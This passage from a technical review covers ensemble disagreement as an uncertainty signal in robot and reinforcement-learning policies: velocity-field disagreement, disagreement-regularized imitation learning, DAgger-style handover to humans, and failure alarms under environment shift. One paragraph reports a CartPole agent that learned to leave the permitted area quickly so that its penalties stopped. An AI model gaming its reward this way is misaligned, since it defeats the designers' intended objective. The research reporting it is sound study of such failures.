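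Mutual information also separates disagreement from the entropy of a single policy, which can be high because several actions are equally good. Mutual information is zero if every member chooses left or right with equal probability, but 1 bit if half the members always go left and half always go right, although the ensemble's average prediction is the same in both cases. *SAFE* (2025) measures the variance among several actions sampled from one robot policy, which captures variation within a member rather than disagreement between members.

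Many recent robot policies make entropy hard to compute. They generate actions by flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it in small steps along a learned velocity field until it becomes a sequence of actions. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, therefore use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They show that it depends only on the difference between the two velocity fields, u₁ and u₂:

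KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ [s/(1 − s)] E‖u₁(x, s) − u₂(x, s)‖² ds

Here s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished action), and E averages over the points x that the first policy passes through. The program follows one member's path from noise to action and, at each step, compares the velocities that the two members give at that point. The result is called velocity-field disagreement.

The average divergence over all pairs of members is an upper bound on the mutual information, but it can be much larger. In the earlier example of two members with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and the average divergence is 1.27 bits. If the members are certain of opposite actions, the average divergence is infinite.

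### An obstacle and a drop

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle that it can pass on either side. Half the ensemble's policies steer fully left (−1) and half steer fully right (+1), so the standard deviation of their actions is 1, the largest possible on this scale. Either choice is safe if the car follows one policy all the way past the obstacle. An alarm based on disagreement would stop the car unnecessarily, and a controller that averaged the actions would steer straight ahead (0) and hit the obstacle.

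Critics trained on successful passes on both sides of the obstacle might all assign each side a value of 10. Their agreement would correctly indicate that neither route is in doubt, but it would not reveal the conflict between the policies. Detecting the danger of averaging would require evaluating the critics at the average action. Even that could fail if no car in the data hit the obstacle, because the critics might interpolate between the two good actions and assign a value of 10 to driving straight ahead as well.

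*Diff-DAgger* (2024) describes the same problem in robot manipulation. Variance among policies distinguishes unfamiliar states from familiar ones if the demonstrations contain only one valid action for each familiar state, but not if they contain several. Whether the policies disagree in a familiar state also depends on how they learn. If half the demonstrations steer at −1 and half at +1, a network trained on squared error does best by predicting 0. With enough data, every member will learn to predict 0, and the ensemble will agree on an action that causes a collision. The members split between left and right only if each one settles on a side.

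Suppose a landslide has left a drop at the end of a road's usual right turn. Every recorded trip took that turn, so every ensemble member takes it too, and the outcome is fatal despite zero disagreement. Critics trained on the same trips all give the turn a high value, with zero spread. If the drop is visible, the camera image differs from the training images and the members might disagree, but they might not, because policies that learned to turn right at a signpost may keep doing so.

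If the critics' data included other drops, they might all give the turn a low value, and the danger would appear in their mean instead of their spread. Policies that only copied safe driving have no output that could show this danger. A critic can also estimate how much a disagreement matters by valuing each action that the members propose. At the obstacle the two proposals have equal value, so the disagreement doesn't matter. At the drop the members propose only one action, so there is nothing to compare.

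### Disagreement as a penalty in imitation learning

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict an expert's action in each recorded state. A small mistake can take the policy to a state the expert never visited, where it has no recorded action to copy and makes further mistakes. If the policy errs at a rate of ε on the expert's states, its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

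Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, use an ensemble to push the learner back towards the expert's states. They first train several clones, each on its own bootstrap sample of the demonstrations. The cost of action a in state s is the variance, across the clones, of the probability they give that action:

C(s, a) = Varᵢ[πᵢ(a|s)]

They compute this cost on the demonstrations and set a threshold at a high quantile of the results. The learner then acts in the environment, receiving a reward of +1 when the cost is at or below the threshold and −1 otherwise. Reinforcement-learning updates on this reward alternate with ordinary cloning updates, and the expert does not have to provide anything beyond the demonstrations.

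*Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)* (2024) tested a reward that only penalised disagreement. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the agent learned to leave the permitted area quickly, because ending the episode stopped the penalties. CMZ-DRIL instead compares current disagreement with a running average, so that the reward is positive when disagreement is lower than usual.

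The cloning updates are necessary too. Suppose an expert takes a poor action 10% of the time in some state. With enough data, the clones all learn the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. They agree about both actions, so neither is penalised, and a learner that minimised disagreement alone could take the poor action every time.

Brantley and colleagues prove that the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most 3uκεT, a bound that grows linearly with T rather than quadratically. Here u is the largest increase in total cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. The proof assumes discrete actions, a class of policies that includes the expert's, and training that gets within ε of the lowest possible cost. The proof also uses the variance itself, while the experiments use the thresholded version.

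The coefficient κ depends on how well the ensemble's disagreement marks the edge of the data. For any set of states U, let α(U) be the largest ratio between how often some policy visits a state in U and how often the expert does. Let β(U) be the smallest variance among the clones outside U. Then

κ = minimum over U of α(U)/β(U)

In the paper's three-state example, the expert visits two states and never the third. The clones' probabilities in the third state are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12, so κ is at most 12. With u = 1, the bound is 36εT, which is smaller than T²ε when T is above 36. For T = 500 and ε = 0.001, 36εT is 18 and T²ε is 250.

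The uniform random numbers come from an assumed prior, and neural clones may differ less. If the clones agree on some action in a state that the learner can reach but the expert never visits, κ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This is because including that state in U makes α infinite, and leaving it out makes β zero. The bound also compares the learner with the expert in an unchanged environment, so it does not apply to the road with the landslide.

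On six Atari games, with 1 to 20 demonstrations, the method beat plain cloning in most settings, often by a wide margin. On six continuous control tasks it did about as well as cloning, except on a walking robot, where it did better with few demonstrations. Brantley and colleagues suggest that cloned policies drifted less from the expert's states in the control tasks.

### When the penalty almost never applies

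In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026) combined camera-like images with continuous actions, which the original experiments had tested only separately. They trained five clones to drive a simulated racing car and set the threshold at the 98th percentile of disagreement on the expert's data. They compared a learner that drew its actions from a normal (Gaussian) distribution and clipped those outside the valid range with one that used a beta distribution, which produces only valid actions.

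With the beta learner, disagreement rarely crossed the threshold in the first 1,000 steps, even when the car was scoring poorly or had left the track, so the reward was almost always +1. A constant reward doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones, but the updates still moved the policy away from its cloned starting point.

The table gives average scores over 100 episodes for one of the two experts they used, which itself scored about 900.

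| Demonstrations | Learner | Cloning only | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gaussian | 30 | 322 | 39 |
| 1 | Beta | 216 | 348 | 143 |
| 20 | Gaussian | 437 | 802 | 218 |
| 20 | Beta | 758 | 572 | 241 |

The disagreement reward helped most when demonstrations were scarce, and even then only for part of training. Petrazzini and Antonelo chose the best checkpoint by the true racing score, which an agent that learns from demonstrations alone would not have access to. They trained each version once. The constant reward cannot fully explain the decline, because the Gaussian learner's score also collapsed even though its reward sometimes turned negative. Larger ensembles, wider networks and changes to the reward did not prevent the decline.

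The formula that reduces disagreement to one number may have contributed. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the clones' actions, the learner's action a scores aᵀΣa. This is the clones' disagreement along the direction of a, multiplied by the square of a's size. If the clones' steering has a variance of 0.04, a full turn (a = 1) scores 0.04 and a slight one (a = 0.1) scores 0.0004. An action of zero scores zero however much the clones disagree, so a car that coasts off the track without steering gets a reward of +1.

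### Handing control to a human

Disagreement can also be used to decide when a robot should give up control. DAgger, an older method, lets a novice policy act part of the time, records what an expert would have done in the states it reaches, and retrains the novice on the growing dataset. This teaches the novice to recover from mistakes, but the novice may have to make dangerous ones first.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets the novice act only if two conditions hold. The variance of the ensemble's actions must be below one threshold (the doubt rule), and the squared distance between the ensemble's average action and the expert's must be below another (the discrepancy rule). Otherwise the expert's action is used. According to *CubeDAgger* (2025), the expert supplies an action at every step, so the method makes training safer but still requires the expert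 to watch throughout.

The doubt rule is based on the assumption that unfamiliar states are risky. Menda and colleagues justify this assumption by supposing that experts stay away from danger, so states unlike the demonstrations are more likely to be near danger. They also assume that the expert usually has one preferred action, which rules out the obstacle example.

They tested the rules on a pendulum with an ensemble of ten networks, setting each rule to let the novice act in the same number of states. Under the doubt rule, these states were close to the training data. Under the discrepancy rule, they were scattered and included dangerous states where the novice and expert happened to agree. On a simulated running robot with five networks, the doubt rule produced a better novice for the same loss in the joint performance of novice and expert. Combining the rules made the joint system more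 cautious but improved the novice only slightly, and only at one setting. The running task had no defined unsafe states, so they used high scores as a proxy for safety.

Menda and colleagues name "bottleneck" states as a weakness. These states are familiar but risky, because an expert sometimes has to go close to danger to finish a task. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by also estimating whether the task will succeed. The robot measures novelty by the variance among policies trained on bootstrap samples. It trains a critic, Q, to estimate the discounted probability of reaching the goal, and defines risk as 1 − Q. It calls a human when either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold.

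The human sets a budget for calls, such as 1% of time steps, and each threshold is set at the level that only 1% of previously visited states exceed. This avoids setting thresholds by hand, but the rate of calls then reflects the human's availability rather than the amount of danger. The robot takes back control when its proposed action is close to the human's and the risk is below the median for states it has visited.

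In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, two earlier methods, call the human when the robot's action is likely to differ from the human's. In HG-DAgger, the human watches and decides when to step in. The intervention figures are averages per successful training episode.

| Method | Success alone | Success with help | Interventions | Human actions |
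|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 24/100 | – | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24/100 | 17/20 | 3.89 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48/100 | 11/20 | 1.46 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | 57/100 | 20/20 | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 49/100 | 12/20 | 0.79 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger, disagreement only | 49/100 | 18/20 | 0.99 | 7.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger, both | 73/100 | 20/20 | 0.88 | 43.6 |

Using both signals gave the best policy. Part of its lead over the disagreement-only version may come from more human control during training, 43.6 actions per episode against 7.8. With a human available after training, the disagreement-only version succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and the risk-only version in 12, though the risk-only version asked for help much less often, 0.33 times per successful episode against 1.39.

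Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with 7.9 interventions, compared with 5.1 tasks and 10.0 interventions for LazyDAgger. On a real surgical robot routing a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 12 of 15 trials and with help in all 15, with an average of 0.4 requests for help per episode. HG-DAgger succeeded alone in 10 trials and with help in all 15.

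The success estimate identifies familiar bottlenecks, where disagreement is low and failure is common. It would not help at the landslide, because it is trained on earlier trips, when the right turn worked. Hoque and colleagues advise trusting the estimate only near its training data, and use disagreement elsewhere.

### Robot policies built from large pretrained models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Training several of these networks takes a lot of computation, so tests use very small ensembles or substitutes for ensembles. Römer and colleagues measured how much the velocity fields of the networks in a small ensemble disagreed, and report that this detected failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. They also used this disagreement to choose which new demonstrations to request.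 On three real-world tasks, this raised average success from 39% to 47% for the same number of demonstrations.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measure disagreement without training a second policy. They make four copies of one pretrained policy, add small random changes to some of each copy's weights, and compute the variance among the actions of all five policies, including the original. All five start from the same random noise, so any difference in their actions comes from the weights. The idea is that small weight changes should have little effect on actions where training has firmly determined the policy's behaviour.

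The experiment covered 6,000 simulated household tasks with moved objects, altered scenes or objects that looked different. Disagreement among the policy copies separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.866. The variance among actions sampled from the unchanged policy had an average AUROC of 0.814 and scored lower than disagreement in all 12 groups of tasks. The entropy of the sampled positions averaged 0.843 and beat disagreement in 6 of the 12 groups. Disagreement therefore outperformed the single-policy measures on average, but its advantage was far from uniform. In the hardest group, where objects had moved, disagreement reached only 0.640.

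In one failure similar to the drop, the policy picked up a bowl and put it where the plate had been in training, although the plate had moved. The copies' disagreement crossed the alarm threshold before the failure, so the copies do not always agree when the policy repeats a memorised action.

When a real robot arm trained to move a green cup was given a black one, disagreement scored 0.862, while random network distillation, which measures only novelty, scored 0.948. The size of the weight changes also needed tuning, which required examples of failure. On 30 trials with the green cup, the AUROC was 0.75 at the best setting and 0.40, worse than chance, when the changes were three times as large.

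Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, examined what makes a measure score well in such tests. They trained pairs of policies on household tasks and compared the pairs' velocity-field disagreement with the success of one policy. Across ten tasks, lower disagreement went with higher success, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Counting the demonstrations for each task gave a higher correlation, 0.82. Seven of the ten tasks had no demonstrations before the policies received extra ones, so a measure could score well just by distinguishing those tasks from the other three.

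Within a task, disagreement barely predicted which starting situations would lead to failure, with an AUROC of 0.55 after ten rounds of extra demonstrations. In these tests, 44% of the variance in success came from differences between repeated runs from the same start, so much of the outcome was luck. In a separate experiment, Keller and colleagues altered the images, instructions or robot state to create larger differences within each task, and the AUROC rose to 0.75. A measure of distance from the training data, computed inside a single policy, did slightly better in both tests, with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.79.

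A single policy's entropy sometimes works because the policy's sampled actions can vary more on tasks it has never seen. This happened before the extra demonstrations, when entropy had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the lack of demonstrations. Once every task had some demonstrations, this correlation fell to 0.21, while the correlation for disagreement between policies was still 0.82.

Unfamiliar inputs were not always harmful. The policies' disagreement detected a single typing error in an unimportant word of the instruction with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with only 0.69 when the target object was moved by 10 centimetres. Across all the alterations, those that were easier to detect tended to reduce success more, but mild image noise caused no observed loss.

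Handing over control when a policy is uncertain also helps only if the fallback performs better in that situation. Keller and colleagues handed uncertain cases to a second policy that had trained on the same kinds of alteration. When the camera on the robot's wrist went black, the second policy succeeded in 50% of runs and the original in none. When something hid most of the target object, the second policy's success rate was 9 percentage points lower than the original's.

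## Whether disagreement warns of failure in unfamiliar environments

In environments where the critics never trained, an alarm based on their disagreement has to go off early enough for someone to act but stay quiet in most safe situations. Researchers have tested such alarms with new maps, faster traffic, moved goals and pure noise, so "unfamiliar" means something different in nearly every experiment.

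### Lava on unseen maps

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a limited number of environments and tested them on new ones without further learning. Agents that performed perfectly in training could still fail dangerously in the tests.

In one gridworld experiment, an agent uncovers a map as it navigates around walls to a goal, and entering lava counts as a catastrophe. The ensemble version has nine Q-networks and takes the action with the highest average value. Another version adds a "blocker", a classifier that estimates the probability that an action will be catastrophic and blocks the action if that probability exceeds 50%. These changes reduced catastrophes on unseen maps compared with a single DQN agent, even after training on only a few maps, and did not lower the share of maps solved.

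A post by OATML (2019), the Oxford research group behind the experiments, includes a state in which moving left leads into lava. One of the nine networks gives that move the highest value, but another move has the highest average value across the networks, so the ensemble avoids moving left.

The agent's choice depends on the average of the nine networks' estimates, not on their spread. If eight networks value the lava move at −10 and one values it at 20, the average is about −6.7, and the agent treats the move as it would if all nine had estimated −6.7. The gridworld result therefore supports averaging, which can cancel one network's mistake, but it doesn't test whether disagreement warns of failure.

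### Predicting a fall in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game with automatically generated levels, in which an agent runs and jumps past hazards. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents with PPO and combined them, but the ensemble did not significantly reduce catastrophes. OATML suspects that combining agents makes behaviour less coherent over time. For example, if some agents would jump now and others two steps later, the ensemble may start one plan and switch to the other halfway.

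The five agents' value estimates were more useful for predicting catastrophes. Kenton and colleagues scored each state by

U = αμ + βσ

Here μ is the mean of the five estimates and σ is their standard deviation. The designer chooses the weights α and β, and an alarm goes off when U exceeds a threshold. Suppose α = −1 and β = 1, and two states both have a mean of 8. The state with a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −7.5, and the state with a standard deviation of 3 scores −5, so a threshold of −6 would flag only the second. With β = 0, both states would score −8.

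The team trained agents on either 10 or 200 levels, ran them on 1,000 test levels, and checked whether the score predicted a catastrophe within the next one or ten steps. With 10 training levels and a one-step window, using the spread as well as the mean predicted catastrophes better than using the mean alone. The spread helped less with the ten-step window or with 200 training levels.

This test is stricter than most tests of the spread because it compares the spread with a simpler signal and measures actual harm instead of novelty. The spread may have helped less after 200 levels because the mean itself had become more accurate, leaving less for the spread to add.

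Two features of the experiment limit how far its results generalise. The test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so they contained new arrangements of familiar parts. The second feature is that a PPO agent's value function estimates the return of that agent's own policy. Five agents that play differently can assign different values to a state even if every estimate is correct, so some of the spread in their estimates may have come from differences in skill or style.

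### Warnings that come after the jump

In CoinRun, a jump into lava can last about five steps, and the agent cannot change course in mid-air. A warning one step before landing therefore comes about four steps too late, even for a human who reacts instantly. The spread across the ensemble helped most with these one-step warnings, which were the least useful and also the easiest to get right.

A ten-step window covers the moment of take-off, but a good score on it doesn't guarantee early warnings. All ten steps before a catastrophe count as positive cases, so an alarm that went off only during the last four, when the agent was already in the air, would catch 40% of the positive cases without preventing any falls.

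The warning may also come later if the ensemble estimates state values (V) rather than action values (Q). V averages over the actions that the policy might take next. Suppose the agent jumps with probability 0.2, and the members' estimates have a spread of 5 for jumping but agree about waiting. The spread of V is then only 1 before the jump and rises to about 5 once the agent is in the air. The spread of Q for jumping would be 5 while the agent could still choose to wait. PPO trains only V, so an alarm based on its value estimates understates disagreement about an action until the agent has committed to it.

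### Faster traffic at an intersection

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, tested an alarm that could change the outcome. A simulated truck had to cross a road with dense traffic, choosing each second whether to go, keep its speed or stop. In training, the cars on that road had desired speeds between 10 and 15 metres per second. In the unfamiliar tests, the upper limit rose in steps to 25. The cars did not react to the truck, which made bad decisions easier to detect.

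One agent, which drove a truck through intersections, used ten Q-networks with randomized prior functions. If the variance of their estimates for the chosen action exceeded a limit, a backup rule stopped the truck, provided that it could still stop before the intersection. Without the limit, collisions increased significantly as the traffic got faster. A strict enough limit reduced them to almost zero, but more episodes timed out with the truck still waiting. In one case, a car approached at 23 metres per second, and the truck waited when the limit was used but pulled out and was hit when it wasn't.

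The truck had time to act on these warnings. It started close to the intersection at 7 metres per second and could brake at up to 3 metres per second squared, so it needed about 8 metres to stop. Once it was too close to stop, the backup rule followed the agent's original choice, so a warning had no effect. At its normal speed of 15 metres per second, the truck would need about 37 metres to stop, so the warning would have to come much earlier.

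The full method uses an ensemble of distributional critics, so it can limit the standard deviation due to chance separately from the standard deviation between members. The table shows its results in familiar traffic.

| Limit on chance | Limit on disagreement | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
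| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Limiting disagreement as well removed the last few collisions and added less than two seconds, while tightening the limit on chance added about 24. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the critics remain uncertain about them. Although 0.3% is only three collisions in 1,000 episodes, the result is evidence that disagreement can be useful even when the environment hasn't changed.

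With weak prior functions or too few ensemble members, the agent still drove reasonably well in familiar traffic but did not reliably detect the danger from fast cars. A designer who tested only in familiar traffic would miss this problem. The truck also observed every visible car's speed directly, so a simple rule that stopped it whenever a car exceeded 15 metres per second might have worked as well as ensemble disagreement. But the designer would have had to know in advance that speed would change.

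### Moved goals

Some tests check only whether the spread differs between a changed environment and the original. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to walk from the left half of a small grid to a goal in the right half. The unfamiliar version swapped the two sides. With ten bootstrapped heads, the average spread for the chosen actions was higher in the swapped grid throughout training, and prior functions widened the gap. Dropout was unreliable, with higher uncertainty in the familiar grid at some stages of training.

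*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, moved the start and goal one column at a time. It also moved the landing pad in LunarLander, where an agent lands a simulated rocket. An alarm went off when the spread was more than one standard deviation above its mean on the training data.

Performance was measured with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that were correct and the share of unfamiliar states that the alarm caught. For bootstrapped heads in the gridworld, the score ranged from 0.674 for the smallest change to 0.958 for the largest tested. The best score in LunarLander was 0.903. Dropout never exceeded 0.738 in the gridworld or 0.484 in LunarLander.

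The lowest gridworld score is weaker than it looks, because an alarm that always sounded could score well too. If familiar and unfamiliar states were equally common, it would catch every unfamiliar state and be right half the time, for an F1 score of 0.667. But the test was also unfair to the disagreement measure. The start and goal each varied over five columns, and after a shift of one column, four of the five were still within the training range. In 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the "unfamiliar" episodes, both positions could therefore have occurred in training. An ideal measure of ignorance should stay low in most of these episodes, but the F1 score would count those low values as errors.

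At the largest change tested, the ranges no longer overlapped, so the high score there is more informative. Sedlmeier and colleagues found that the bootstrapped heads' spread rose and the agent's return fell as the environments changed further. These are averages over 30 runs per environment, so they show that the spread ranked environments by difficulty, but not that it identified the runs that would fail. Identifying those runs was also the harder task in Keller and colleagues' tests of robot policies.

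### Pure noise and disturbed controls

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) judged ensembles much less favourably in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*. They set four requirements for uncertainty estimates. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as an agent trains longer in one environment, and it should be higher in environments very different from that one. An agent that chooses actions by sampling from its epistemic uncertainty, as in Thompson sampling, should also learn from less experience and cope better with new environments than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty.

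One study added four methods of estimating uncertainty to DQN and tested them on three small control tasks, including LunarLander. In the main test of unfamiliarity, random noise replaced the observed state at every step. Ensembles and dropout met the study's requirements for choosing actions but detected the noise poorly. Their uncertainty estimates also rose or failed to settle during training. One possible reason is that the spread of the estimates grows with returns, which increase as an agent improves.

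Deep kernel learning and posterior networks detected the noise very well. Both methods turn the state into a compact internal representation and measure how close it is to the training data. A posterior network estimates how dense the training data are at that point and converts the density into an amount of evidence, n. It then combines the learned parameters χ with cautious default ones:

χ_post = (n₀χ₀ + nχ)/(n₀ + n)

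The defaults χ₀ have a fixed weight n₀, which was 1 in the experiments, so they contribute 1% of the result when n is 99 and 99% when n is 0.01. The network's estimated uncertainty is high in the second case. An ensemble has no such mechanism, and its members can agree by chance on any input.

But pure noise is an odd test of a warning system. Each state has no connection to the last, so a detector could identify the problem from the transitions without estimating any values. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) bases detection on transitions. The agent in the noise test also had no task it could succeed at, so the result is weak evidence about whether disagreement can identify the dangerous states in an otherwise manageable environment.

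The milder tests disturbed the agent's observations, its actions or the environment's responses. Deep kernel learning and posterior networks consistently gave higher uncertainty when observations were disturbed. Disturbed actions were the hardest case for every method, as expected, because the critic receives an ordinary state and the agent's intended action, neither of which indicates that something else will happen. When the environment's responses were disturbed, agents that sampled from their epistemic uncertainty still earned high rewards. Charpentier and colleagues argue that uncertainty should be highest where an agent cannot generalise, so a warning in those runs would have been unnecessary.

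Charpentier and colleagues may have reached different results from Sedlmeier and colleagues because they used different ensembles as well as different tests. Charpentier and colleagues trained separate networks that each predicted a mean and a variance, without prior functions. Sedlmeier and colleagues used multiple output heads on shared layers, with prior functions in some versions. The claim that ensembles detect unfamiliar states is therefore too broad to judge without specifying the type of ensemble and the change in the environment.

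### Slowing down, resetting and keeping clear

Robots can also respond to disagreement by slowing down before they need to stop. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) trained several networks to predict whether a small flying robot or a model car would collide. The planner combined the predicted probability with the networks' uncertainty and penalized fast collisions more than slow ones. The robots moved slowly in unfamiliar surroundings and sped up as the networks' uncertainty fell.

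Suppose the penalty is the square of the speed multiplied by the sum of the predicted probability and the spread. If the predicted probability is 0.1, raising the spread from 0.02 to 0.2 raises the sum from 0.12 to 0.30, so the robot has to reduce its speed by 37% to keep the penalty the same. If the warning was false, the robot has lost some time but can carry on with its task.

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) addressed the timing problem in *Leave No Trace*. Their agent learns a second policy that returns it to its starting conditions, along with an ensemble of critics that estimate how well this return would go. The agent checks these estimates before each action, and if they are too low, it abandons the attempt and resets. Under the most cautious rule, one low estimate is enough. This check suits situations like the CoinRun jump because it happens before take-off and assesses whether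 the agent could still recover after the action. However, all the critics might overestimate the chance of recovery from a hazard they have never met.

In 2018, Lütjens and colleagues used uncertainty estimates to help a simulated robot navigate safely around pedestrians. The networks' collision predictions varied more for pedestrians who moved in ways absent from training, and the robot gave those pedestrians more room.

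All three designs predict something closer to harm than an ordinary return, so their disagreement is easier to read as a sign of danger.

### A model that contradicts its critic

Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, obtain a similar signal from one value function and one learned model of the environment. The model predicts the next k rewards and the state that follows them, and the value function supplies the rest of the estimate:

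v_k(s) = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k + γᵏV(s_k)

At k = 0, this is the value function's direct estimate. If the model and the value function were both perfect, every k would give the same estimate. The standard deviation of the estimates across values of k therefore measures how inconsistent the model and the value function are with each other.

In the earlier TD example, the critic's estimate was 10 and its target was 11.8. A model that predicted the same transition would give v₀ = 10 and v₁ = 11.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9. With only these two estimates, the standard deviation is half the size of the TD error on an imagined step, and the agent can calculate it before acting.

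Filos and colleagues trained a model and value function on data that left out one corner of a five-by-five grid. The inconsistency was higher at that corner than in visited cells. It spread into neighbouring cells as the model looked more steps ahead, so the number of steps affects how early the signal appears. With 20 steps, the pattern resembled that of an ordinary ensemble of value functions.

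The grid's noise parameter was also raised from 0.1 to 0.5, making movements more random than in the original setting. A policy that avoided inconsistency was still good at staying out of the unseen corner. In five video games with generated levels, inconsistency was low on training levels and higher on new ones. With more training levels, inconsistency on the new levels fell and performance on them improved.

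This trend resembles the one in CoinRun, where the spread added less after training on more levels. However, Filos and colleagues reported averages across levels for the games and did not test whether inconsistency predicted individual failures. The signal also needs many simulated futures in random environments, because sampling noise grows with the number of steps and can be mistaken for inconsistency.

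A model and a value function can also agree because of how they were trained. Dreamer, one of the agents tested, learns its value function entirely from futures simulated by its model, which pushes the two towards consistency. Filos and colleagues expect training on real data to prevent solutions that are consistent but wrong. That protection is weaker where there are no real data, which is where an agent most needs a warning.

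### Which changes raise the spread

The two-weight model, whose members disagreed only along the direction that the training point left free, helps explain the mixed results.

In Sedlmeier's swapped grid, the goal appears in cells where it never appeared during training. The inputs for those cells were always zero in training, so the weights attached to them kept their random starting values, like w₂ in the simple model. Those random values can make the heads disagree. The truck's critics, by contrast, had already learned how value changes with a car's speed, and they may all have extended the same trend beyond 15 metres per second. That would fit Hoel and colleagues' finding that the alarm needed a strong prior to force disagreement at those speeds. In a new CoinRun level, every element is familiar and only the arrangement is new, so the size of the spread is harder to predict.

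A change in the environment that leaves the critic's inputs unchanged cannot raise ensemble disagreement at first. Altered controls or physics may raise it later, once they lead the agent into states that look unfamiliar, but by then it may be too late to recover.

Newer work mostly makes early warning look more promising. In Zanger and colleagues' door task, ensembles with prior functions and independent targets helped the agent choose what to refuse long before its policy left the recorded routes. An alarm for CoinRun or the intersection might benefit from similar training, though the door task measured returns and involved no sudden physical danger.

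False alarms are harder to compare across the studies because AUROC and F1 scores don't give the false-alarm rate an operator would experience. Sedlmeier's threshold of one standard deviation above the mean would flag about 16% of familiar states if their spreads were normally distributed. If it also caught every unfamiliar state, 86% of its alarms would be correct in a test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar states. But if only one state in 100 were unfamiliar, 10,000 states would produce 100 correct alarms and about 1,570 false ones, so 6% of the alarms would be correct.

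Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar states. Waiting until the spread has been high for several steps in a row is another way to filter out isolated peaks. In CoinRun, an alarm that waited for three high readings would have to start detecting the danger at least two steps before take-off, and the spread helped least with predictions made that early.

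## Errors that all members share

The networks in an ensemble usually share their inputs, architecture and reward signal, and often their data. A fault in any of these can give every member the same error, which doesn't show up in their disagreement. Experiments are needed to find out how large such an error can grow while disagreement stays low.

Two studies from 2026 measured this directly, but with ensembles of dynamics models instead of critics. A dynamics model predicts how the world will respond to an action. A robot can use one to plan by predicting where several sequences of actions would lead and choosing the best sequence.

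### A slippery floor and a change of lighting

Under covariate shift, an agent meets inputs that were rare or absent in training, but each input still leads to the same outcomes as before. New lighting has this effect on a robot with a camera. Under concept shift, familiar inputs lead to different outcomes. If the robot's floor becomes slippery, that is a concept shift, at least at first, because the same push in the same scene now sends an object further.

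A change that leaves the inputs the same can't affect the ensemble's disagreement. In very wide networks trained on fixed targets, disagreement doesn't even depend on the outcomes in the training data.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested both kinds of shift on a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. A frozen, pretrained image network, the encoder, turns each camera frame into a set of features. Three predictors each predict the next frame's features from the features of the last three frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the next action. To measure error in physical units, Khan and Šiljak trained a small separate network, a probe, to estimate the block's position from the features, then compared its estimate from the predicted features with the true position in the simulator.

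The experiment used 200 pairs of rollouts. Both rollouts in a pair had the same starting state and actions, but something changed partway through one of them. The predictors received the last three real frames and predicted one step ahead. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged rollout. "Observed error" is the distance between the predicted features and those of the actual next frame.

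| Change | Physical error | Observed error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |
| New lighting | 1.04 | – | 1.13 |

The new lighting did not change the physics, and the 1.04 comes from the probe's errors on the relit images. This harmless change still raised disagreement more than any other. The slippery floor lowered disagreement by almost a quarter, and an alarm set to go off in 5% of unchanged rollouts went off in only 2% of those with a slippery floor.

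The result for the shove is less surprising, because the shove could not have been predicted from the inputs. Two steps later, however, the displaced block was visible in the inputs, and disagreement was 0.74 times its normal level.

### The motion that the predictors ignored

The slippery floor also makes some inputs unfamiliar, so concept shift alone doesn't explain the result there. When the block slides on after a push, the frames show it moving with nothing touching it, which did not happen in training. A simple classifier, given the same three frames of features as the predictors, could tell the slippery floor from the normal one with an AUROC of 0.77.

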